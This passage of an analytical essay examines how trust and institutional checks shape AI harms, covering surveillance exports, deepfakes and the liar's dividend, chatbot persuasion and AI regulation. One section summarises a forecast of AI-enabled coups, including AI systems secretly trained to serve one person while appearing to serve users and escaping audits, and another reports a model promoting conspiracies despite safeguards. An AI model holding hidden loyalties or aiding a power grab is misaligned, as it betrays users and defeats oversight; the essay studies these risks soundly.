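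China was about 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while US exports had no such tilt. Autocracies and weak democracies also seem to buy it in response to unrest. When unrest rose by a standard deviation in one of these countries, the chance that it bought surveillance AI from China in the same year rose by 7 to 10 points. Mature democracies showed no such response. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese infrastructure investment did not, so it is unlikely that China was simply doing more business of every kind with countries in turmoil.

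Elections became less fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the imports caused this, since a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Imports from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate is less certain. If the association reflects what buyers want, limiting Chinese exports alone might only lead those buyers to switch suppliers.

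The study's comparison of how many countries later became consolidated democracies is its most striking, but also its weakest. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, one made that transition, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. Even if imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

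Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that 11 African countries have spent more than $2 billion on face recognition and car tracking, citing a report from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. Nigeria alone has spent more than $470 million. According to the South China Morning Post, the institute's researchers found that governments often used systems sold for public safety against opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists.

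African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* adds that the institute found little independent evidence that the cameras reduce crime, and clearer evidence that they appear around protest routes and opposition activity. Their location is ambiguous evidence of intent, because they also appear in central business districts, where police worried about theft would put them. The lack of an adequate remedy is more telling. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, quotes the report's conclusion that none of the 11 countries gives citizens an adequate way to obtain redress when smart surveillance goes wrong.

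### Whether checks on power change the effect

If weak checks make surveillance technology more dangerous, the same equipment should lead to more repression where checks are weak. Carter and Carter tested this with records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Most of the money went on telecommunications and surveillance equipment, so the study isn't about AI alone. They used trends in countries that received no equipment to estimate how much repression each recipient would have had without it, then compared this with what happened.

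The measures of repression are expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries' political systems. The table shows the estimated effect of receiving at least $1 million of Huawei technology, and higher numbers mean more repression. The last two columns show the gap between autocracies and democracies and its margin of error. We calculated the margin from the published uncertainties, assuming the two sets of countries are independent.

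| Type of repression | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocking websites | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | ±0.21 |
| Shutting down the internet | 0.43 | −0.13 | 0.56 | ±0.33 |
| Monitoring social media | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | ±0.42 |
| Arrests for online content | 0.21 | −0.18 | 0.39 | ±0.38 |

Carter and Carter conclude that Huawei's technology increased digital repression in autocracies and had no clear effect in democracies. The increases in autocracies were 10% to 25% of the usual difference between an autocracy and a democracy.

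This is close to a test of amplification, but with checks on power instead of trust. Measured by extra harm, the technology added more repression in autocracies than in democracies. But the evidence is much stronger for shutdowns and blocked websites than for monitoring, the type of repression most like AI surveillance. The estimated effect on monitoring was half as large in democracies as in autocracies, a difference well within the margin of error. Democracies may be worse at preventing surveillance than other abuses, because voters notice when the internet goes down but may never find out that the police are reading their posts.

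Expert ratings can be biased, because an expert who knows that a dictator has bought Chinese equipment may assume that repression has grown. Carter and Carter checked for this by looking at Chinese aid and weapons, which would also make China's presence obvious, and found no similar rise in the ratings. They got much the same results with Freedom House scores.

Within democracies, active civil society groups, the rule of law and free media seemed to limit repression. Costa Rica shows how these checks can work. Its president, Carlos Alvarado Quesada, quietly set up a unit in 2018 that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies. He later said it was meant to improve policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings and Alvarado closed the unit. The unit may have been badly run rather than malicious, but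 prosecutors could search the offices without first establishing a motive.

Uganda's 1995 constitution also guarantees privacy, but the government ignored that guarantee and later passed laws that gave it more freedom to monitor people and punish what they wrote online. Zambia held competitive elections, but Huawei reportedly helped security forces under President Edward Lungu intercept journalists' messages and arrest the journalists. Voters removed Lungu in 2021, but elections were a slower check than Costa Rica's prosecutors and came too late to prevent the reported arrests.

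Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including Lavender, Xinjiang's police platform, British face-recognition vans and Moscow's Sfera, which lets metro passengers pay with their faces. They had expected the features that make abuse possible to vary with the type of government, but found them in both autocracies and democracies. By 2022, police had used Sfera to detain 141 Moscow residents over protests. In the United States, police must log a reason when they search the records of Flock Safety, whose number-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities. Investigators found that many of these entries were too vague to audit. Informal sharing of the data has also let federal agencies get round state laws.

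The study by Sania and colleagues is a useful warning against assuming that a democratic country's systems are safe, but it covers only one system per country, treats systems of very different scale as comparable, and leaves the features that prevent abuse for later work. A mass detention programme is far worse than a vague search log, though both can involve weak oversight. The study therefore shows that democracies build systems open to abuse, but not that abuse is as likely or as severe in democracies as elsewhere. Of the six systems, only a welfare-fraud system in Amsterdam had been formally shut down, by city officials after audits for bias.

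### The forecast that AI could enable a seizure of power

Surveillance helps leaders control the public, but they still depend on soldiers and officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that much more capable AI could end that dependence. Their paper is a forecast about AI systems that outperform human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and nobody has seized power in the way it describes.

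They see three ways in which such systems could help a small group, or even one person, take control of a country:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey the leader personally.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone at an AI company could train a system to serve them while it appears to serve its users, and governments and armies might then adopt it.
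- **Exclusive access:** a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into their opponents' computers.

In South Korea, soldiers could see where they were and decide how fully to carry out their orders. Machines built to obey the president would not have held back. But an army would first have to give machines so much control that it no longer depended on human soldiers, and other institutions would have to let this happen without insisting on limits. Rival groups would also have to lack AI good enough to resist with. How likely this is depends partly on how fast AI advances. If one group gained a large lead within months, courts and legislatures might have no time to respond, while slower progress would give them longer to set rules and give other groups a chance to catch up.

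Secret loyalties are the hardest of these to judge from past experience. A corrupt general has to recruit other officers one at a time, and any of them might talk. A hidden instruction in a widely used AI system could in principle reach thousands of positions at once. But it would have to go undetected in tests by the company, the army and any outside auditors, so the danger depends on how good those tests are.

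AI could also make a coup harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build systems that refuse to help with coups, that auditors check these systems for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the most capable ones. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened soldier. But even if the public trusted the machine, it would still need overseers to decide which orders are illegal and to check that nobody had altered it.

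### Distrust as a sign of weak checks

The evidence so far is about institutions. Carter and Carter grouped countries by political system, and Beraja and colleagues grouped them by how democratic they were, but neither measured whether the public trusted its leaders. Using public trust in place of checks on power could even reverse the result, because people in several authoritarian states report high trust. In Nigeria and Egypt, which are among the African countries with no adequate means of redress, most respondents to the Melbourne survey said AI rules were adequate.

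Weak checks, like corruption, can be a confounder, because people who learn that the police track protesters without consequences will trust the police less. Public distrust is therefore a useful sign that something is wrong, but an unreliable one, because people can react only to abuses they know about.

A trusted leader without checks may be more dangerous than a distrusted one, because fewer people object. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party won a large legislative majority in 2021 and promptly removed the judges of the constitutional court. Their replacements allowed Bukele to run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had seemed to forbid, and he won about 85% of the vote in 2024. Many Salvadorans had a strong reason to support him, since murders had fallen steeply. But their support also made it easier to dismantle the institutions that could restrain him or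 a later president. None of this required AI, but any Salvadoran government that now acquires a powerful surveillance system will face weaker courts.

Voters elsewhere also tend to forgive leaders they favour. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures. Few people would abandon their own party's candidate over such measures. The study measured party loyalty rather than trust, but the partisan swings in American trust suggest that the two are closely related.

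Yoon was in a weaker position than Bukele. His approval rating was about 20% before he declared martial law, and crowds gathered at parliament to oppose him. Their distrust of Yoon may have helped the legislators who resisted him.

The best reply to all this is that distrust can itself weaken the checks on leaders. People who think elections are rigged may not vote. A leader can more easily ignore a court that the public despises, and victims who expect nothing from the authorities may not report abuse. If so, distrust helps cause the misuse of AI, even where it began as a reaction to bad government.

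Distrust of the police may discourage people from reporting crime. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016), by Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk, found that Milwaukee residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, made fewer emergency calls to report crime after a newspaper revealed that police officers had beaten an unarmed Black man, Frank Jude. Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data in 2020 and disputed the finding, which the original researchers defended. Even if the finding is right, the calls were about crime in general, and people may behave differently when they want to report the police themselves. The distrust also came from real misconduct, which a campaign to restore confidence in the police would not have addressed.

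The evidence on voting is mixed, because anger at a government can lead people to vote. In Zambia, turnout rose from about 56% in 2016 to about 70% in 2021, when voters removed President Lungu. A single election can't show that distrust raises turnout in general, and Zambians also had economic grievances. But it does show that citizens can lose confidence in a government and still vote. They had to believe that their votes would count, which required trust in the election but not in the president.

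AI could make this kind of trust more important. If leaders need fewer officials, fewer insiders can refuse orders or leak, and stopping abuse depends more on judges, journalists and voters. Public distrust of all three would then remove more protection than it did when soldiers and clerks could also resist. This is the most plausible way for distrust to worsen governments' misuse of AI, but it is still a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to know how much people trusted their courts and elections before a government acquired surveillance AI, and then see whether, among countries whose courts had the same formal powers, repression grew more where trust was low.

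## How distrust affects faked recordings and the denial of real ones

Judges, journalists and voters often learn about abuses of power from recordings. AI can weaken this evidence because people can use it to make deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered images, audio or video that show something that did not happen. People may believe a deepfake because it fits what they already suspect, or dismiss a genuine recording because anything might be fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit a guilty person gains from such doubt the "liar's dividend".

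People who distrust politicians are more likely to believe a faked recording of one taking a bribe, while people who distrust recordings are more likely to doubt a real one, which makes it easier for the politician to deny.

### How far one clip should move a listener

Suppose an audio clip appears in which a politician seems to admit taking bribes. Listeners know it could be fake, but they think such a clip is three times as likely to appear if the politician is guilty as if the politician is innocent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, they should multiply the odds they assign to guilt by three. A listener who thought guilt 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9) should now think it 25% likely (odds of 3 to 9).

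The table shows three listeners. The last column shows the result if they think fakes are so common that the clip is only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the politician is guilty as if the politician is innocent.

| Belief in guilt before the clip | After a clip three times likelier if guilty | After a clip 1.2 times likelier if guilty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% |

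Distrust of politicians increases the clip's effect only up to a point. The clip moves a listener most, by about 27 points, if they start out thinking guilt is about 37% likely. The listener who starts at 90% moves by only 6 points, because their belief can rise by at most 10. If voters abandon a politician once they think guilt is more than 70% likely, the clip changes only the middle listener's vote. A fake may therefore do more damage in a moderately suspicious society than in a thoroughly cynical one.

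Distrust of recordings has the opposite effect. In the last column, a real recording harms a guilty politician as little as a fake harms an innocent one.

Selective distrust is worse, because it leaves people open both to believing fake recordings and to dismissing real ones. For example, a voter might think two politicians are each 50% likely to be guilty, then hear equally good clips of both. The voter might judge the clip of the opponent to be three times as likely to exist if the opponent is guilty as if the opponent is innocent, but judge the clip of the favourite to be only 1.2 times as likely. The voter would then think the opponent 75% likely to be guilty and the favourite about 55%.

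### The Slovak election of 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a faked audio clip spread online. In it Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly denied that it was genuine, but their denials were hard to publicise because the clip came out during Slovakia's pre-election "silence period", when the media may not discuss election developments. The clip seems to have circulated widely on Telegram channels that supported Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Fico said nothing about it, though other prominent politicians shared it.

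Fico's party won by 23% to 18%, and commentators speculated that this was the first election swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reject that conclusion. Much of the speculation rested on exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead, and the paper suggests that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls also question people who have just voted, so a clip released two days earlier would have affected both the polls and the result, and a gap between them points to polling error.

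Support for Fico's message also had deeper causes. Almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, pro-Russian websites had been active since at least 2010, and the war in Ukraine had brought an energy crisis and many refugees. The clip may still have had an effect, but nobody measured how many votes it changed, and a 5-point lead is a lot to attribute to one recording.

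De Nadal and Jančárik nevertheless take low trust seriously and find it "hard to imagine more fertile ground for the deepfake." Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

This is plausible but needs qualifying. People who were already sure that elections were rigged had little to learn from a clip about rigging, except who was supposedly doing it. Šimečka's party also had no seats in the outgoing parliament, so distrust of the government wasn't directly distrust of him. People had good reason to doubt the government, which had been chaotic and had collapsed in December 2022, but years of disinformation had encouraged further doubt. Disinformation may therefore have caused some of the distrust that later made people receptive to the fake.

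The politicians who shared the clip presented a fake as genuine, a tactic that is the reverse of the liar's dividend. A politician who does this can always claim to have been fooled, and a realistic fake makes that excuse more believable.

### Real and alleged fakes in Sudan

In Sudan, people have both faked recordings and denied that real ones were genuine since war broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines how people reacted on social media.

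In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, posted audio in which the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers found that it was AI-generated. Of the 106 most-liked comments that Mohamed analysed, 82% rejected the post and 9% accepted it. Suspicion of Gould and his motives made up 37% of the reasons commenters gave for rejecting it, while the use of AI made up only 10%. Another 16% of the reasons came from people who believed the audio was real and defended what al-Burhan seemed to be saying. Distrust protected most of these commenters from the fake, but they might well have believed the same audio if someone on their own side had posted it.

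In the second case, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other men. Of 105 top comments, 91% rejected his denial and 2% believed it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate three people interrupting one another and using local slang, which was a good argument in 2023 but is much weaker now. Others said they had never trusted Ardol. A denial works only if people believe it, so a politician with a bad enough reputation may gain nothing from one.

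The third case concerns Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war, army supporters spread a rumour that he was dead and dismissed real videos of him as AI-generated. In a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 378 people had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, and 47% of them thought it was fake or weren't sure. The denials came from Hemedti's enemies rather than from Hemedti, who had no wish to deny the videos, and many people who wanted him dead had a reason to agree with them.

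These cases suggest that Sudanese people judge recordings largely by whom they support. The cases can't show whether low trust makes this worse, because Mohamed had no higher-trust country for comparison and the most-liked comments on a post don't represent the public. Some of the distrust was deserved, since Sudan's national television shared an AI-generated recording of Hemedti, made by members of the public, after others had identified it as fake.

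### Few deepfakes in Taiwan and India

Taiwan and India both held national elections in 2024, and observers there expected many deceptive fakes. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in the two places, including fact-checkers, journalists and, in India, people who made political content for a living. The interviewees had seen relatively few deceptive fakes. Indian creators mostly used AI to flatter or mock politicians, and they often made this obvious, for example by giving an image a cartoonish look.

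Fear of the law and concern for reputation were two reasons. Indian creators worried about defamation charges, and in Taiwan anyone who shared a deepfake of a candidate risked prison. The founder of an Indian social media firm said he would get no more work if people in his small industry caught him deceiving the public. Law and reputation are two of the four things that Schneier says make strangers behave reliably, and both depend on institutions or clients who punish dishonesty.

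People also judged recordings by their context. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake because the New York Times, CNN and the BBC would have covered a real endorsement. That reasoning works only for someone who trusts these outlets to report such news. Someone who thinks they hide the truth wouldn't take the lack of coverage as evidence of a fake. This is one of the clearest ways distrust of the media could make a fake more effective, though the interviews didn't test it.

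Legal and social restraints do little to stop foreign governments or anonymous accounts. Daepp and colleagues worry more about "AIPasta", the use of AI to write many versions of one message so that it seems to come from many people. A burst of these posts followed a Taiwanese government alert whose English version mistakenly described a satellite as a missile. The propagandists could exploit a real official error without faking a recording. The interviews are also limited, because fact-checkers can describe only the fakes that somebody detected.

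### Namibia, where trust in election authorities was high

Namibia looks like the opposite of Slovakia. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, says 74% of Namibians reported high trust in their election authorities and 75% thought journalists could report without government interference. It treats both as protection against disinformation. It also says the 2024 election had no verified deepfakes, though many "cheapfakes" (simpler manipulations) circulated.

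The distinction between cheapfakes and deepfakes is not always clear. The best-known cheapfake was an image of the ruling party's candidate, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, collapsing at a rally. CIVICUS also describes it as AI-generated, which makes it a deepfake by the definition used here. Other cheapfakes included a video of Joe Biden appearing to endorse her and an audio clip of a candidate making tribalist remarks. Most were crude and had little effect, and Nandi-Ndaitwah won with 58% of the vote.

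High trust is only one possible reason for this. About 62% of Namibians were online and only 23% used social media, so many voters may never have seen the fakes. Trust also didn't prevent opposition parties from challenging the result in court after ballot shortages and technical failures. They complained about how officials had run the election, and a public that trusted those officials completely would have been slower to ask what had gone wrong.

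### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Country cases can't separate the effect of a denial from everything else that affects a politician's standing. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested denials directly in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some read a transcript and others watched the video.

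The researchers then randomly varied the politician's response. Some participants saw no response, while others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed opponents.

Across the experiments, false denials of text reports raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a denial. Support rose among members of both the politician's own party and the other party.

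Denials failed against video in three of four tests. In the fourth, held in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Partisan feeling was probably high then, and more people had heard of deepfakes than in the first experiment, but the researchers couldn't tell which of these mattered.

The text result is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because politicians denied written reports long before deepfakes existed, and claiming misinformation did not work significantly better than a simple denial. It worked better than an apology, but only by 0.10 standard deviations. Whether denials reduced belief in the scandal depended on how the question was asked. In the last experiment, which had the clearest question, 44% of those who saw no response believed the politician had made the remarks, compared with 35–36% of those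 who read a denial.

These experiments also don't show whether denials work better on distrustful people. Schiff and colleagues broke down their main results by party but not by trust in the media, which they measured only after participants had read the politician's response, to see whether denials would lower it. Denials didn't lower it compared with no response. Only 23–33% of participants who saw no denial trusted the media, so we know that the liar's dividend exists in a low-trust public but not whether it would be smaller in a more trusting one.

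### Newer experiments with genuine video

More recent work suggests that denial can work even against video. In an early 2024 experiment reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the denial rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology.

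That difference is large partly because the comparison was with an apology, which confirms the accusation. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, the comparison Schiff and colleagues used for video. Grohmann and colleagues' statistical model also attributes only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gain to people's belief that the video was fake. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from the politician not admitting to being drunk at work.

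In the German study, people who believed more strongly that the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). They answered both questions after the denial, so doubting the video could have lowered their trust as easily as low trust could have made them doubt it.

*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) found that people who saw an accusation that a genuine political speech was misinformation or a deepfake considered the speech less credible, and still did days later, though their views on the policy didn't change.

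All these experiments took place before today's video generators were widely available. *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, Williamson's summary of the American experiments for policymakers, gives the same warning. People who regularly see convincing fake videos have better grounds for doubting a real one, so denials of real videos, which worked poorly in 2021 and 2022, may work better now.

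### Denials in court

In court, a false denial can help the accused even if the judges don't believe it, because disproving it may stall the trial. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers what happens if a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court says that AI cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. Saying this takes almost no effort, but proving the video genuine may require the original file, specialist software and expert witnesses.

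Dashti proposes a three-step procedure. First, whoever submits a recording shows where it came from. An opponent who wants a closer examination must then give a specific reason for doubting that recording, such as a missing original, and not just say that AI can fake anything. If the reason is good enough, the judges order checks in proportion to the doubt. The accused never has to prove that the recording is fake, so the burden of proof stays with the prosecution.

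Such a rule could make empty denials much less useful, but it settles the matter only in court. A public that thinks the judges are corrupt may still believe the commander.

### Fakes in a higher-trust and a lower-trust country

Michael Hameleers and colleagues come closest to comparing deepfakes' effects in countries with different levels of trust. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes their experiments with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, where people trust the press more than Americans do. In 2021 the Americans saw either a genuine speech or a fake in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch saw either a real speech by Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, or a fake in which he attacked immigrants.

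The results were almost the same in both countries. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, but thought worse of the politicians anyway. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, while opponents' ratings were already so low that they could hardly fall further. Most of the damage faded within a week.

If distrust of the press strongly amplified the effect of fakes, the Americans should have reacted more. They did in one respect, since seeing the video twice increased the damage only in the United States. But the researchers used a different politician and a different speech in each country, and two countries are too few to isolate the effect of trust. The fakes were also implausible, with voice actors and visible glitches. Reactions in the two countries might have differed more if the fake had been believable and had matched existing suspicions,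 as in Slovakia.

The experiments also show a limit to the belief-updating example, in which a clip does harm only by changing what listeners believe. Petrova reports that fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the fakes but did nothing to restore the politicians' reputations. Some of the harm evidently came from the impression the video left, which trust in fact-checkers would not have prevented.

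### Whether fears about AI and elections are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI-made misinformation were exaggerated. They gave three main reasons:

- **Quantity:** false content was already plentiful, and what limits its influence is how few people want it.
- **Quality:** simple fakes already persuade those inclined to believe them, and most other people get their news from mainstream sources.
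- **Personalisation:** tailored messages still have to reach voters, and political messages rarely change many minds.

Simon and Altay largely kept to this view after the 2024 elections, in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). Distrust is important in their argument because the people who seek out misinformation tend to be strong partisans or to have little trust in institutions. By their reasoning, a country with more distrustful people has more demand for fakes, whether or not AI makes them cheaper.

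De Nadal and Jančárik reply that studies showing low consumption of misinformation come from a limited range of countries. Slovaks' trust in news is extremely low, so they probably consume more misinformation than people in the countries researchers usually study. Much misinformation also spreads through private messaging apps, where researchers can't count it, and a small group of believers can have a large political influence. These objections are reasonable, but they mainly show that the effect is unknown. De Nadal and Jančárik give no figure for how much misinformation Slovaks consume.

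Daepp and colleagues agree that deceptive deepfakes were rare in 2024, but they think fear of the law and of losing their reputations held creators back more than technical limits or a lack of demand did. This matters for the amplification claim because, if they are right, deepfakes should become more common where courts don't enforce the law and dishonest consultants keep their clients. AI would then add more harm where institutions are untrustworthy, whatever the public thinks of them.

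Later evidence has weakened the third of Simon, Altay and Mercier's reasons. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In Canada and Poland, the chatbot moved opposition voters by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, far more than political advertisements usually do. The effects were smaller in the United States. Participants had also agreed to talk to the chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade busy and suspicious voters to do so.

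By the American midterm elections of 2026, some experts worried more about denial than about deception. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily says the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake, rather than that fakes will dupe people. This is his judgment rather than a measured result, and it fits poorly with the earlier failure of denials against video. It is more convincing as a warning about a public that sees fakes every day and whose trust in government information has fallen.

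Widespread suspicion could also send people back to sources they trust. Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues tested this with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025). Readers who learned how hard it is to tell AI images from real photographs trusted all news less, including the newspaper's. Yet they visited its website more often afterwards and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. A reliable source is more valuable when fakes are common. However, these readers already had a newspaper they relied on, which someone who distrusts every outlet does not.

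### Using AI against conspiracy beliefs

AI may also be able to correct false beliefs that distrust encourages. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short written conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief also fell among people who had believed strongly and said the theory was important to them.

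This is encouraging because such people often distrust the officials and journalists who would normally correct them. The chatbot had an advantage over a standard fact-check because it could answer the specific evidence each person gave. Its apparent neutrality seems to have mattered less. In a later experiment with 955 people, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about equally well.

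But believing a conspiracy theory isn't the same as distrusting institutions in general. People who distrust AI companies may also refuse to have the conversation, whereas those who join a paid study have already agreed to listen. So the experiments are better evidence that facts can persuade distrustful people who take part than that a government or company could reach those who don't.

The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. When told to argue for the theory, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, raised belief nearly as much as a version without them. Participants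 also trusted AI more after it argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it.

Correcting the false claims in a second conversation reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Both remedies depend on the chatbot's operator wanting people to know the truth. A distrustful person who takes advice from a chatbot instead of a newspaper still relies on an institution, and may know even less about how that institution makes decisions.

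## How distrust affects regulation, disclosure and the race between developers

Many Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so effectively. Holding both views can be rational, because poor regulation may still be better than none. Economists have a model of when this is the case.

### Why distrustful people ask for more rules

*Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, begins with the observation that governments regulate more in countries where people distrust one another. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. The pattern doesn't hold among poor countries alone, partly because some formerly socialist countries combined high distrust with light regulation.

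In the model, some people are honest and others aren't. Anyone can open a business, and its output is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Honest owners harm nobody, but each dishonest owner does damage worth more than 1 to the rest of society, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods. Voters decide whether to leave entry free or to require a permit.

The officials who grant permits come from the same population, so they are as likely to be honest as anyone else. An honest official can't tell good applicants from bad ones and refuses them all. A dishonest official sells permits, but honest owners won't buy them, and dishonest owners will pay a bribe of *b* only if their business would produce more than *b*. The official's income is then proportional to *b*(1 − *b*), which is highest when *b* is 1/2, a bribe that half of the dishonest owners can't afford.

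Let *h* be the share of honest people and *e* the damage that each dishonest owner does. Total output minus damage is 1/2 − (1 − *h*)*e* without permits and (1 − *h*)²(3/4 − *e*)/2 with them. These formulas leave out a tiny bonus that the original gives to honest owners. The second formula squares (1 − *h*) because, under the permit system, a business opens only when a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official. The table shows the results when *e* is 1.5.

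| Share of honest people | Output minus damage, free entry | Output minus damage, permits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 |

Permits stop some useful businesses, so they do more good than harm only when fewer than about 63% of people are honest. In the last row every official takes bribes, yet regulation still cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.38, because the bribe keeps out half of the harmful businesses. Voters can therefore reasonably want more regulation even when they know the officials are corrupt.

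In the model, a society can also get stuck with both dishonesty and permits. When officials sell permits, honest people can neither run a business nor collect bribes, so parents have a reason to raise dishonest children, whose dishonesty keeps up the demand for permits. Dishonesty brings no advantage in a society where everyone is honest and anyone is free to start a business.

Survey answers broadly fit this account. Within a country, people who distrust others are more likely to say that competition is harmful and that the government should take more responsibility. Aghion and colleagues treat this as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not as proof. Being cheated by a company might make someone both distrust strangers and want more rules.

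In the model, a corrupt permit system protects the public only because many business owners can't afford the bribe, but the largest AI developers could all afford it. If every business in the model produced more than 1/2, the most profitable bribe would be one that every owner could pay, and corrupt officials would keep nobody out. Corrupt regulation might therefore offer some protection against the many small firms that could sell, say, voice-cloning software to fraudsters, but would do little to restrain the largest companies.

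### Confidence in government and the demand for AI rules

If the model applied to AI, distrustful people should want AI regulation more than trusting people do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) offer a rough test in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Survey respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, all above the midpoint. Confidence in the national government made almost no difference. After adjusting for country, age, education, income and views of AI, people with high confidence scored only 0.12 points above people with low confidence, with a margin of error of about 0.15. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63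 points above those who saw it as an opportunity.

So people who distrust the government want AI regulation about as much as other people do. The model might suggest they would want it more, while one might expect people who doubt the regulator to want it less. This is an imperfect test of the model, which is mainly about distrust of other people and of business, because the analysis left out trust in other people. But it did include confidence in technology firms, and people who distrusted the firms weren't keener on regulation either. That counts against applying the model to AI unchanged.

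Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, which estimates how much each feature of a proposal affects people's choices by varying the features at random. Respondents each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

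Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only 2.9 points more likely if the government wrote the rules. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government-made rules, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by the firms.

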